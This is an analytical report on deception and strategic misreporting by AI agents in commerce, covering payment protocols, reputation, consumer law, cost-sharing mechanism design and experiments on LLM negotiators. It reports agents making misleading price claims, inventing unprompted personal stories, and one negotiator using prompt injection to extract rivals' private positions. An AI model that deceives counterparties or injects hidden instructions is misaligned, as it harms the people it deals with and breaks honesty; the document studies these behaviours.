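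Agents built on language models also tend to withhold information more often than they lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents with private information rarely told an outright lie, according to one of the two models that judged them, but they made misleading claims or left out facts that would have helped the other side. The agents without the information were generally too trusting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that buyers in a supply-chain experiment posed as a different type at an average rate of 4 percent or less and truthfully revealed their type about half the time. A language model assigned these labels too, and the paper treats them as exploratory. The argument about unravelling doesn't strictly apply to these conversations, because the agents could make claims without proof, but withholding information from a trusting partner is profitable whether or not claims need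 proof.

### What a commercial agent can prove

Evidence can support many of the claims that agents make in a sale, but it usually leaves a related claim open.

| What the agent reports | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Its company's identity | A signature linked to a company register | Whether the owners also trade under other names |
| Its authority to spend | A limit signed by the user | Whether the user would sign a higher one |
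| Its stock | A warehouse record or an inspection | Whether it has more stock elsewhere |
| Its delivery record | Receipts signed by customers | Whether it has left out failed deliveries |
| An outside offer | A signed and dated quotation | Whether it has a better offer |
| A deadline | A contract with a delivery date | What a delay would really cost |
| A seller's reservation price | Invoices for some of the costs | Rebates, and what else the seller could do with the goods |
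| A buyer's reservation price | Usually none | Almost everything |

Most of these gaps are omissions, and someone else's records can fill some of them. If a marketplace logs every delivery itself, a seller can't leave out the late ones. A postman couldn't hide a letter if the post office gave the other postman the full list. A reservation price is harder to check, because it may exist only in the user's head or in the agent's instructions.

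### Agent payment protocols

Several companies have published rules for purchases by AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of the most detailed. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker and relies on signed documents called mandates.

The merchant first signs a checkout, which records what it is selling and at what price. The agent then prepares a Checkout Mandate for the merchant and a Payment Mandate for the companies handling the payment. If the user is present, they review the purchase on a screen that no language model controls, then sign. Otherwise, the agent signs the final mandates and attaches "open" ones, in which the user has already approved limits and named the agent's cryptographic key. Ordinary code, not a language model, must check the signatures and limits. Each mandate contains a hash, a short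 code calculated from the checkout. If anyone alters the price or the goods, the hash no longer matches.

These checks expose an agent that claims authority it doesn't have, and a merchant that changes the terms after signing them. They also make it hard for a user to deny having approved a purchase. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw, although AP2 leaves the resolution procedure to others.

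A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. A merchant can sign a checkout for goods that it doesn't have. The signature helps prove the lie afterwards, because the merchant can't deny what it promised. If it raised the chance of proving a lie that gains the merchant $100 from 10 percent to 90 percent, the fine needed to deter the lie would fall from $1,000 to about $111. The signature doesn't cover a claim that the merchant's agent made in conversation, such as "another customer wants the last one", unless the claim appears in the signed checkout.

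AP2 doesn't reveal whether either side would have accepted a worse price. A user's agent might show a merchant a mandate with an $80 limit as proof that it can't pay more, but the mandate proves only what the user has authorized so far. If the merchant rejects it, the specification allows the agent to present another open mandate, which the user could give a limit of $100.

A mandate can also reveal too much. The agent must share only the limits needed for each check, but whoever checks that a price of $85 is within a $100 limit has to see the limit. If the merchant does the check, it learns that the user would have allowed $15 more. The merchant has already signed the price of this sale, but it could use the information in the next one. Putting the limit in the Payment Mandate would send it to the payment companies instead.

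Two other protocols, both introduced in 2025, prevent or expose some kinds of cheating but don't check whether the parties' statements are true. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a user's agent give a merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount, so the agent can't spend more than that amount and the merchant can't charge more. Agent2Agent, from Google, is a general system for messages between agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to connect to it. A signed card makes impersonation easier to detect, but the publisher can still exaggerate the agent's skills.

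### Repeated dealing and new names

If agents expect to meet again, a liar can lose future business as well as paying a fine.

Suppose a seller earns $20 on each honest sale, and after every sale there is a 90 percent chance of another with the same customers. The seller can then expect nine more sales, worth $180. If the customers would leave after discovering a lie, a lie that gains $50 is unprofitable when the chance of discovery is above about 28 percent.

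A lie damages a seller's reputation only if someone discovers it. Customers soon find out if a seller lied about having an item in stock, but they may never learn that the seller would have accepted $10 less. Software can make some lies easier to detect, because the same agent may repeat them in many negotiations. If each of 100 customers independently has a 1 percent chance of discovering a lie, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. The other customers benefit only if they hear about the lie and can tell that they are dealing with the same seller.

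A seller with a bad reputation may change its name. If a new identity costs $1 and customers treat newcomers like established sellers, discovery costs the seller $1 instead of $180. When customers discover the $50 lie half the time, a new identity has to cost at least $100 to deter the lie. A marketplace could impose this cost by preventing newcomers from earning anything on their first eight sales, but honest newcomers would pay it too. A refundable deposit of $100 would be cheaper for them, since they would lose only the use of the money.

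Proof of identity helps if it links an agent to something hard to replace, such as a registered company. AP2 links a purchase to a user's signature, or to the key of an agent the user has authorized. According to the payments company Eco, AP2 doesn't establish who the agent is, which is the purpose of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The owner of a verified agent could still run several others.

### Where the law draws the line

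In many legal systems, someone who makes a false statement of fact to obtain a contract may have to cancel the contract or pay damages. Courts and professional bodies have traditionally been more tolerant of bluffing about one's limit. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but according to an official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or statements about what settlement a party would accept, as statements of material fact.

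A buyer's agent that says "I can't go above $80" when its limit is $100 therefore takes less legal risk than one that says "another seller has offered me $80" when nobody has. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival offer to get a higher rent. The riskier claim is also the one a court can check more easily. A rival offer either exists or doesn't, and the supposed rival can testify, while a limit may be impossible to establish and may change during the negotiation.

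A company may be liable for a false claim even if its software made it. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led to a contract may owe damages unless it can show it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A company that let a language model invent stock figures might struggle to show this.

Businesses that deal with consumers face stricter rules. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses breaks the law. *Free agent?*, by the law firm Ashurst, notes that the authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover, including for misleading practices, whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. A company with a turnover of $50 million could therefore be fined up to $5 million. If the company kept its gains,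 that fine would be enough to deter a scheme worth $500,000 only if the authority caught more than one such scheme in ten and imposed the maximum fine each time.

In October 2026, four other UK regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, explaining how existing law applies to personal AI agents that act for consumers. In November, they wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring such agents to market. The same month, the Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects from firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents for financial services.

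European Union law already bans traders from making false statements or misleading omissions. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published in November, would put these bans in a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also keep a list of banned practices, which includes rushing a consumer into a decision by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. A seller's agent that invented such a deadline would break this rule, but a consumer's agent that invented one to get a lower price would not, because the rules apply only to traders.

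## Which domain a commercial negotiation belongs to, and what follows

A marketplace that wants honest agents first has to know which lies would pay there. Four questions about the transaction usually settle this.

1. Could each side meet its needs alone, at a cost that doesn't depend on the other side? Two shops with their own vans could each make their own deliveries. A buyer and a seller couldn't complete a sale alone.
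2. Could one side's actions block the other's plans or do some of its work? If not, and each side can manage alone, the domain is task-oriented. If so, and each side has a fixed goal, the domain is state-oriented.
3. Would either side accept a partial or second-best result? If so, the domain is worth-oriented. What matters is what the user would really accept. A shop that asks for delivery by Friday may take Monday at a discount.
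4. In a task-oriented domain, how do costs combine? If an extra job ever adds more to a whole list than to part of it, costs aren't concave, and decoys may pay even under an all-or-nothing deal.

### A shared order

Suppose a supplier charges $10 per order plus $2 per item. Agent 1 needs four items and agent 2 needs two others. They would pay $18 and $14 if they ordered separately. One order for all six items costs $22, so they can save $10 between them.

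Either agent could order alone without affecting the other, so the domain is task-oriented. The first item on a list costs $12 and each later one adds $2, so an item never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter one, and the costs are concave. They aren't modular, because the two lists have no items in common and the combined list would have to cost $18 + $14 = $32, whereas it actually costs $22.

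Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 places the joint order with probability

(22 + 18 − 14) / (2 × 22) = 13/22.

Its expected cost is $13, so it gains $5. Agent 2's expected cost is $9, so it also gains $5.

Suppose agent 1 hides two of its four items. The two lists now appear to cost the same, so the agents toss a fair coin. If agent 1 places the order, it adds the hidden items and pays $22. If agent 2 places it, agent 1 needs a separate order, which costs $14. Its expected cost is

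½ × 22 + ½ × 14 = $18,

which is what it would have paid without any agreement. The lie has cost it the whole gain.

| What agent 1 declares | Its chance of placing the order | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its four items | 13/22 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Three items, hiding one | 11/20 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Two items, hiding two | 1/2 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Seven items, inventing three decoys | 19/28 | $3.07 | $5.00 |

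Agent 2 gains $5 in every row because the declared saving is always one $10 order charge, however many items agent 1 declares. Agent 1 therefore bears the full cost of its own lies. When it hides items, it alone risks having to pay a second order charge.

### Splitting the bill

Two companies would probably rather split the bill, $13 to $9, than draw lots for it. Each would then pay its expected cost for certain, but the incentive to lie would depend on who places the order.

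Suppose the items are data files, and both agents need the same file. If agent 1 always places the order, it can leave that file off its list and still get it, because agent 2 has asked for it. Agent 1's declared stand-alone cost falls by $2, and its share of the bill falls by $1.

A marketplace could prevent this by placing the order itself and giving each agent only what it declared. Write a and b for the declared stand-alone costs and C for the cost of the combined list. Agent 1's bill is

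½(C + a − b).

If agent 1 hides tasks that would cost h on their own, subadditivity ensures that neither C nor a falls by more than h. Its bill then falls by at most h, but it has to spend h on the hidden tasks. If it invents tasks, neither C nor a can fall, so its bill can't fall either. The same limits apply if it does both. In the shared order, if agent 1 hid two items, it would pay a bill of $9 plus $14 for a separate order, a total of $23 instead of $13.

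This argument holds whatever agent 2 declares, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy in every subadditive task-oriented domain. The two bills add up to C, so the rule needs no subsidy, and neither agent pays more than it would alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't consider this rule, but the result follows from their definitions. The rule also avoids the exception to their theorem on hidden tasks, because the liar never gets to do a hidden job along with the declared ones.

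The marketplace must do the work at a cost that everyone knows. If only the marketplace knows the cost, it can overcharge.

### Seven transactions

| Transaction | Domain | A lie that can pay | A rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled deliveries, no limit on what a van carries | Task-oriented | Hiding or inventing parcels under a fixed division | An outside carrier and a split bill |
| Pooled deliveries, five parcels per van | Task-oriented, not concave | Inventing a parcel that fits in a half-empty van | The same |
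| Pooled deliveries to a warehouse with limited space | State-oriented | Leaving out a job that the partner will do anyway | Allocating the space beforehand, then the same |
| A shared order for data | Task-oriented, often concave | Hiding a file that the partner also needs | A marketplace that places the order and splits the bill |
| Time on a fixed pool of computers | State- or worth-oriented | Misstating demand, or how long the user would wait | For the mix of resources needed, dominant resource fairness |
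| A meeting | Usually worth-oriented | Inventing an appointment | The middle of three times, if each user has a single favorite |
| A supply contract | Worth-oriented | Shading the price or the value of an issue | None that is also voluntary, unsubsidized and fully efficient |

### Deliveries with limited space

In one of the state-oriented domains that Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe, agents deliver containers to warehouses in rented trucks that hold five containers each. The domain is state-oriented because the warehouses have limited room, so one agent's containers can fill a warehouse and keep the other's out. The truck limit alone wouldn't make it state-oriented, because an agent can always rent another truck.

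The limit on a truck's load still matters because it can stop costs from being concave. Suppose each truck carries five parcels and each trip costs $10. A northern and a southern town lie on separate roads, so each trip can serve only one of them. Agent 1 has seven northern parcels and two southern ones, so it needs three trips. Agent 2 has three northern parcels and two southern ones, so it needs two. Together they need only three trips, which saves $20. Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 does all the work two-thirds of the time, and each agent gains $10 on average.

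Agent 1 now invents an eighth northern parcel. The parcel would fit in agent 1's second van, so agent 1's own list still takes three trips, but the combined list now appears to take four. Agent 1's chance of doing the work falls to 5/8. If agent 1 draws the work, it leaves the parcel out and makes three trips, so its expected cost is 5/8 × 30 = $18.75 and its gain rises to $11.25. If agent 2 draws the work, agent 1 hands over an empty box. Agent 2's gain falls to $5.

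An agent can also hide a goal when the warehouse is full, as in the garage example. If both agents want an old container moved out, agent 1 can hide that goal and let agent 2 move it. If the owner allocates the space and clears it before the agents negotiate, the remaining work is task-oriented. But the companies may then misreport how much space they need.

### Data, discounts and computers

When the agents draw lots, the $10 order charge makes it much harder to gain by hiding a shared data file. An agent that hides a file its partner also needs lowers its expected share of the cost by $1, but risks having to place a separate order costing $12. It gains only if, after the lie, it would still place the joint order more than eleven-twelfths of the time. If agent 2 needs a single file, agent 1 gains only if it needs at least 38 files, including that one.

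A bulk discount can make decoys profitable. Suppose items cost $10 each, or $8 each in orders of ten or more. Agent 1 needs eight items and agent 2 needs five, so they would pay $80 and $50 separately, or $104 for a joint order. Under an all-or-nothing deal, each gains $13. Agent 1 could buy ten items for the same $80, so it claims to need ten. The joint order now appears to cost $120, and agent 1's chance of placing it falls to 5/8. Its expected cost is 5/8 × $104 = $65, so its gain rises to $15, while agent 2's falls to $5. If the supplier applied the lower price only to items after the tenth, costs would be concave and agent 1 would not gain from the lie.

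Renting computers from a provider that can always supply more is task-oriented, but sharing a fixed number of machines isn't, because one user's job delays another's. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model of a shared resource, each unit of waiting costs an agent 1. If two agents can use the resource at once, and three agents need it for two, three and two hours, one can wait two hours while the other two start. An agent alone would never have to wait, so every stand-alone cost is zero, and an agent that has to wait gains nothing by that measure. The agents therefore have to bargain over how long each is willing to wait, and each has a reason to understate its limit, as at the narrow bridge.

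Some rules for sharing computers reward exaggeration instead. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, and some users ran pointless loops to qualify. A rule called dominant resource fairness gives users equal shares of whichever resource each needs most, such as memory or processors, and no user can gain by misstating the mix it needs. When demand changes over time, users can gain by lying under a natural extension of the rule, but only up to a limit.

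### Meetings

Whether scheduling a meeting is state- or worth-oriented depends on the users' preferences. If each user finds some times acceptable and is indifferent among them, the agents can list those times and pick one at random from the overlap. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because leaving out an acceptable time only risks having no meeting, and adding an unacceptable one risks having the meeting at that time.

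When users prefer some times to others, an agent can gain by claiming that its user is busy. Suppose a morning meeting is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and an afternoon one is worth 6 to Ana and 10 to Ben. If both agents are honest, they toss a coin and each user expects 8. If Ana's agent blocks the afternoon and Ben's agent is honest, Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 6. If Ana's agent blocks the afternoon and Ben's blocks the morning, there is no meeting. Checking calendars wouldn't help much, because an agent can create an appointment instantly.

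### A supply contract

Companies already use agents for contracts of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone have AI negotiators that make binding deals with suppliers.

Suppose an order is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs the supplier $80,000. Early delivery would be worth another $30,000 to the buyer and cost the supplier another $10,000. If the supplier's costs are public and the two split the declared gain equally, an honest buyer pays $110,000 for the order with early delivery and gains $20,000.

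If the buyer says early delivery is worth only $12,000, the price falls to $101,000 and the buyer's gain rises to $29,000. But if it says $9,000, early delivery no longer appears worthwhile, so the parties agree on standard delivery for $90,000 and the buyer gains only $10,000. As with the two issues in the earlier example, the buyer does best by understating the value of what it wants, but not by so much that the deal no longer includes early delivery.

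The buyer could instead post a price for standard delivery and a bonus for early delivery, and let the supplier choose. The supplier would then have no reason to misreport its costs, but the buyer would still have a reason to offer a bonus below $30,000. If the buyer offered $12,000, a supplier with an extra cost of $15,000 would deliver at the standard time, even though early delivery would be worth more to the buyer than it would cost the supplier.

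Quality is easier to deal with if the buyer can test the goods on arrival, because the contract can then include a penalty.

### What the theory predicts

If agents pursue their users' gains and can work out which reports pay, the theory makes several predictions that an experiment could test:

- When costs are concave and the agents use an all-or-nothing lottery, inventing tasks should never raise an agent's average gain. Hiding tasks should raise it only for an agent whose list costs more than its partner's, and usually by little.
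- If the same agents switch to a fixed division of the same tasks, some lies should become profitable and agents should tell them more often.
- When van limits or bulk discounts stop costs from being concave, the agent with the costlier list should invent tasks that add nothing to its own cost.
- Fines should reduce phantom tasks but have no direct effect on hidden tasks or decoys.
- In bargaining over a price, buyers should understate their limits and sellers should overstate theirs, and they should lose some sales that would have produced a small gain. The shading should shrink as more traders compete.
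- In deals with several issues, agents should understate how much they care about an issue they expect to win.

If agents lied as often when lying loses them money as when it makes them money, the theory would not explain their behavior, even if its theorems were correct.

A further prediction, inferred from how software works rather than proved as a theorem, is that penalties will protect fewer cost-sharing deals than the "T/P" entries in the table of twenty-seven cases suggest. A software agent can reserve a computer, or place an order that it later cancels, as easily as it can write a database query, so many tasks that would be phantoms for a human negotiator are probably decoys for a software agent.

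A marketplace could reverse this by making tasks harder to create, for example by accepting only parcels that a customer has already paid for. It could also charge for each declared task. In the van example, an agent gains $1.25 by inventing a parcel, so a charge above that would deter it, but honest agents would pay the charge too.

### Where the assumptions fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results assume that all agents have the same cost function and know it. If each company knows only its own delivery costs, handing over a job becomes a sale in which both companies' reservation prices are private, so the obstacles to honest and efficient trade apply again. A lottery may also give the work to the company that does it at a higher cost.

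Agents must also keep their agreements, and an all-or-nothing deal gives the loser a reason to back out. In the shared order, agent 1 would pay $22 if it lost the draw but only $18 if it then abandoned the deal and ordered alone. Agent 2 would save $8 by backing out. Deposits of more than $4 from agent 1 and more than $8 from agent 2 would remove that incentive. Splitting the bill reduces the need for deposits because neither agent ever pays more than it would alone. It also suits risk-averse companies, although the theory assumes that companies are indifferent to risk. A small company in agent 2's position might prefer even its stand-alone cost of $14 to a 9/22 chance of paying $22.

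Agents that meet repeatedly could take turns instead of drawing lots. Over 22 identical orders, agent 1 would place 13 and agent 2 would place 9. But if an agent knows in advance that it will place the next order, it can safely hide an item that its partner also needs. The deterrent works only if the agents declare their tasks before they find out who will place the order.

Approximate costs, like approximate plans, can bring back the incentive to lie. Finding the shortest delivery route soon becomes impractical as the number of stops grows, and the theorems apply to estimated routes only if the estimates also meet the theorems' conditions.

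For example, suppose three roads leave a depot. The eastern road has stops at 2 and 8 kilometers, the western one has a stop at 3, and the northern one has a stop at 9. Agent 1 has parcels for the far eastern stop and the northern one. Agent 2 has parcels for the far eastern stop and the western one. The roads form no loops, so true route lengths are concave and neither agent can gain from decoys under an all-or-nothing deal. But suppose the software estimates the length of a route by always going to the nearest remaining stop. It correctly estimates 40 kilometers for the combined list, and each agent gains 8.

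If agent 1 invents a parcel for the near eastern stop, the software plans a 44-kilometer route that goes there first, turns back to the western stop and then heads east again. The route should have stayed the same length, because the van passes the near eastern stop anyway. The estimate for agent 1's own list doesn't change. Agent 1's chance of doing the work falls from 13/20 to 7/11, and its gain rises to about 8.5 kilometers. A designer therefore needs to check both the map and how the software's estimates combine.

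Finally, the agents have to trust the lottery. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability* describes one that agents can run without a trusted outsider. Each agent chooses a random order of the participants, encrypts it and sends it to the others. Once everyone has all the encrypted messages, the agents reveal their keys and combine the orders. One honest agent is enough to make the result random, even if all the others conspire. However, the last agent to reveal its key can work out the result first and withhold the key if it dislikes the result. The agents would need a deposit or a deadline to prevent this.

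All these rules also assume that an agent reveals only what it chooses to declare. PYMNTS describes a competition in which one AI negotiator used prompt injection (hidden instructions) to make its opponents disclose their private positions.

### More than two agents

Some worthwhile deals need at least three agents. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives the example of three agents in a circle, each holding one item. Each agent holds its second choice, and its left-hand neighbor holds its favorite. Any swap between two agents would leave one of them with its third choice instead of its second, but a three-way exchange gives all three their favorites.

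The split bill extends to any number of agents if the marketplace uses the Shapley rule, which charges each agent the cost it adds, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. In a subadditive domain, hiding tasks that would cost h on their own can't lower an agent's charge by more than h in any order, and inventing tasks can't lower it at all. Telling the truth therefore remains a dominant strategy.

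With 20 agents, calculating the full average requires the cost of more than a million possible groups. Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead draw one order at random, which requires only 20 costs and gives each agent the same expected gain as the full average. The argument for honesty applies to each order separately, so it also holds for a single random order.

Even honest agents may refuse to stay together. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, each of three postmen would walk 4 units alone. Any two could have their letters delivered in 5 units, and all three in 8. The whole group therefore saves 4 units, while any pair saves 3. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 3 of the units saved, which requires a total of 4½, more than the 4 available. If the three split the savings equally, each gains 1⅓, but two of them could leave and gain 1½ each.

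This can't happen if costs are concave, because the Shapley value then gives every subgroup at least as much as it could save alone. If computation takes time or money, different groups may hold together. Yagodnick and Rosenschein cite research by Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser, who found that the stable groups for agents that face these limits differ significantly from those for fully rational agents.

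Larger groups also allow agents to lie about who they are. If three buyers share the $10 order charge equally, each pays $3.33. If two of them pose as a single buyer, together they pay half the charge, $5 instead of $6.67. Telling the truth about their items is still best for each buyer, but the marketplace would also have to check their identities.

Bargaining by successive offers is harder to extend to more than two agents. With two agents, a concession is an offer that the other agent likes better than the previous one, and that agent can check this for itself. Endriss compares seven ways of defining a concession to a group.

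| Type of concession | What the new offer must do | Bargaining always ends | Someone can always concede before agreement | The other agents can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Be better for every other agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | Be better for at least one other agent | No | Yes | If they share information |
| Pareto | Be better for at least one other agent and worse for none | Yes | No | If they share information |
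| Utilitarian | Raise the total of the others' gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the smallest of the others' gains | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' gains | Yes | If all gains are positive | No |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the agent making it | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the seven has all three properties. Suppose three agents each propose a plan worth 2 to the proposer and 1 to each of the others. If one agent switches to another's plan, that other agent gains but the third does not, so nobody can make a strong concession. A utilitarian concession is possible, but no agent can confirm that the others' total gain has risen without knowing all their values.

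Endriss also describes a simpler procedure, in which every agent proposes one deal and the group adopts the one with the largest product of gains. This procedure is efficient and stable for any number of agents when they know one another's values. When those values are private, the group has to rely on what agents declare, and agents have the same reasons to misreport as in a two-agent negotiation.

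## Do language-model agents follow the incentives?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that a company programs its agent to maximize its gain, so their agents lie only when lying increases that gain. An agent built on a language model may also lie for other reasons. Suppose a seller's agent claims that an item cost $60 when it cost $40. The rules of the negotiation may make the claim profitable, the user may have asked the agent to bluff, or the model may have learned to bluff in training, perhaps from text in which people haggle. In the last case, the agent may bluff even where it gains nothing.

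The last two causes appeared in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which agents built on Claude traded the real belongings of 69 employees. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. While haggling over a bicycle, the agent complained that it had worn holes in its boots. Another agent was arranging for someone to spend a day with its user's dog, free of charge. It explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Nobody asked for that story, and it had no obvious benefit. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online.

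To find out which cause is at work, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. Few experiments do this.

### What users tell their agents

A user can be honest with an agent that misleads everyone else, and the agent needs that honesty to misreport well. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. If the buyer tells the agent only about the $500, the agent will turn down an offer of $700, and the buyer will miss a gain of $300. If the agent knows the real limit, it can claim a lower one and still accept $700 if the seller won't go lower.

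This changes if the agent is too candid. In Project Deal, the cowboy advertised for a bicycle and said he had up to $100 to spend. Every participant had a budget of $100, so this probably revealed little, but an agent that announced a real limit would weaken its user's position. The user could respond by giving the agent a false limit. In the earlier example of splitting the difference, with limits between $0 and $100, a buyer with a limit of $90 does best to name about $68. The buyer could enter $68 as the limit, and an honest agent would pass it on. This works as well as having an agent that lies if there is a single exchange of prices, but less well in a longer negotiation, because the agent would walk away from a final offer of $75.

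Project Deal also gives some evidence on whether instructions to bargain hard affect results. Before trading began, Claude interviewed the participants about their prices and how they wanted to negotiate, and some asked for hard bargaining. Sellers who did so sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. It also found no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

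This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because the market was small and friendly, the traders were colleagues, and the analysis didn't count false statements. Anthropic notes that the result is in tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

### Changing only the rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* comes closest to isolating the incentive that the rules create. Five agents each ranked five possible partners, such as employers or schools, and a matching procedure used the rankings to assign partners. Each agent's goal was to get a partner as high as possible on its true list. The experimenters varied the procedure but kept the goal the same. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials for each combination of model, procedure, preferences and setting. Each agent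 knew everyone's true preferences, which made profitable lies easier to find.

In one procedure, random serial dictatorship, the agents choose in random order from the remaining partners, so a false ranking can only hurt the agent that submits it. Agents told the truth 99 to 100 percent of the time.

In deferred acceptance, each agent applies to its first choice. Each partner provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. No acceptance is final until the end, so an agent loses nothing by trying its favorite first. The Boston procedure makes acceptances final immediately. An agent that applies first to a popular partner and is rejected may find that its second choice is already full, so it may do better to rank a safer option first.

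The agents responded to this difference. With two sets of preferences previously tested on people, the agents told the truth 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for people. Under the Boston procedure they often misreported, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* found that this frequently got them a better partner than they would have had if everyone had been truthful.

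More complicated procedures produced more mistakes. Under top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Lying never helps, but Gemini's agents typically told the truth only 70 to 90 percent of the time. A modified version of deferred acceptance sometimes rewards lying. With the same two sets of preferences, the agents told the truth 87 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for people. Many of the agents that lied ended up with worse partners. Agents also told the truth about four percentage points less often when the experimenters described the problem as a job market than when they described it as school or nursery admissions.

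The agents may have remembered the right answers. Their written reasoning sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Memory would help less with an unfamiliar procedure, and it could mislead an agent if the published analysis is wrong. A model that recalled Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theorem about all-or-nothing deals would conclude that hiding tasks never helps, and would miss the lie available to an agent whose list takes more work than its partner's. The misreporting in *Engineering Simplicity* showed that memory isn't reliable even for well-known procedures.

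A smaller test shows why an inaccurate report isn't always strategic. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The agent with the highest value, 90, bid 90 in all 30 trials when it ran on Llama 4 Scout. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, with an average within one unit of its true value. The next-highest value was 65, so the agent still won every time, and its own bid couldn't change the price it paid. An agent trying to pay less would have had no reason to bid above 90, so these misreports look more like imprecision than lying for gain.

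### Bargaining with private limits

Haggling gives agents a stronger reason to mislead, and they do. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price was at least the seller's. The experimenters ran 80 negotiations for each of five models under each of four conditions, with both agents in a negotiation using the same model. In two conditions, one agent knew both agents' price limits and the other knew only the range containing its partner's limit.

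The prompt gave each agent a role, a short persona and its own limit, with no instruction to deceive. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 had a true minimum of $1.32 but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and the loaf sold for that price. In its private note, the seller wrote that naming $2.30 would signal that a deal was close.

GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (completely helpful to the other side), with 1 for statements that were technically true but misleading.

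| Model | Honesty of an informed seller | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Honesty of an informed buyer | Uninformed seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70% | 1.02 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69% | 1.01 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66% | 1.16 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59% | 1.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58% | 1.23 | 64% |

The informed agents misled their partners and still got less than half the gain. Standard bargaining models predict they would get most of it.

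The prices explain much of this. About two-thirds of the uninformed agents opened with a price their partner could have accepted only at a loss. An uninformed seller might open at $2.80 to a buyer whose limit was $2.50, because it knew only that the limit could be as high as $3. Agents that knew both limits rarely did this. They opened more moderately and conceded more than when both sides were informed.

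Misleading messages did little to help the informed agent. When the experimenters let GPT-5.2's agents exchange only prices, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage, so the informed seller did better without messages. When the buyer was the informed side, removing the messages made no significant difference. In this setting, the agents seem to lie without working out whether the lie will change the price.

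The honesty scores depend on a judge, unlike the prices, and are uncertain. One author rated 20 negotiations by hand, many chosen because the automated judges disagreed. The author's scores matched GPT-5.2's exactly only 27 percent of the time and were generally harsher. A second automated judge, GLM 5.2, also found more outright lies than GPT-5.2 did. The main scores therefore probably make the agents look more honest than they were.

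Erdogan and colleagues tested how agents running on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, behave when they know more about each other. They told every agent to maximize its own gain. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and a program paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact value or cost.

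With exact figures, sellers on every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models offered less relative to their values. Many worthwhile trades then failed. The agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64 percent of the possible gain instead of 95 percent, and those on Grok 4.7 achieved 62 percent instead of 97 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's agents lost less than two percentage points.

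A low bid in this market is a demand for a bigger share, not a misreport, because the sellers already know the buyer's value. If a buyer would pay $90 and a seller would accept $60, any price in between could be stable if both expected it. But if the buyer expects $65 and the seller expects $85, they don't trade. So publishing everyone's limits would remove the opportunity to lie about them, but it wouldn't make these agents trade efficiently.

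In a separate test, agents swapped several kinds of goods, and a mediator proposed nearly optimal exchanges. The experimenters had told the mediator exactly how much each side valued the goods. If the mediator had asked the agents instead, each would have had a reason to exaggerate how much it valued what it wanted.

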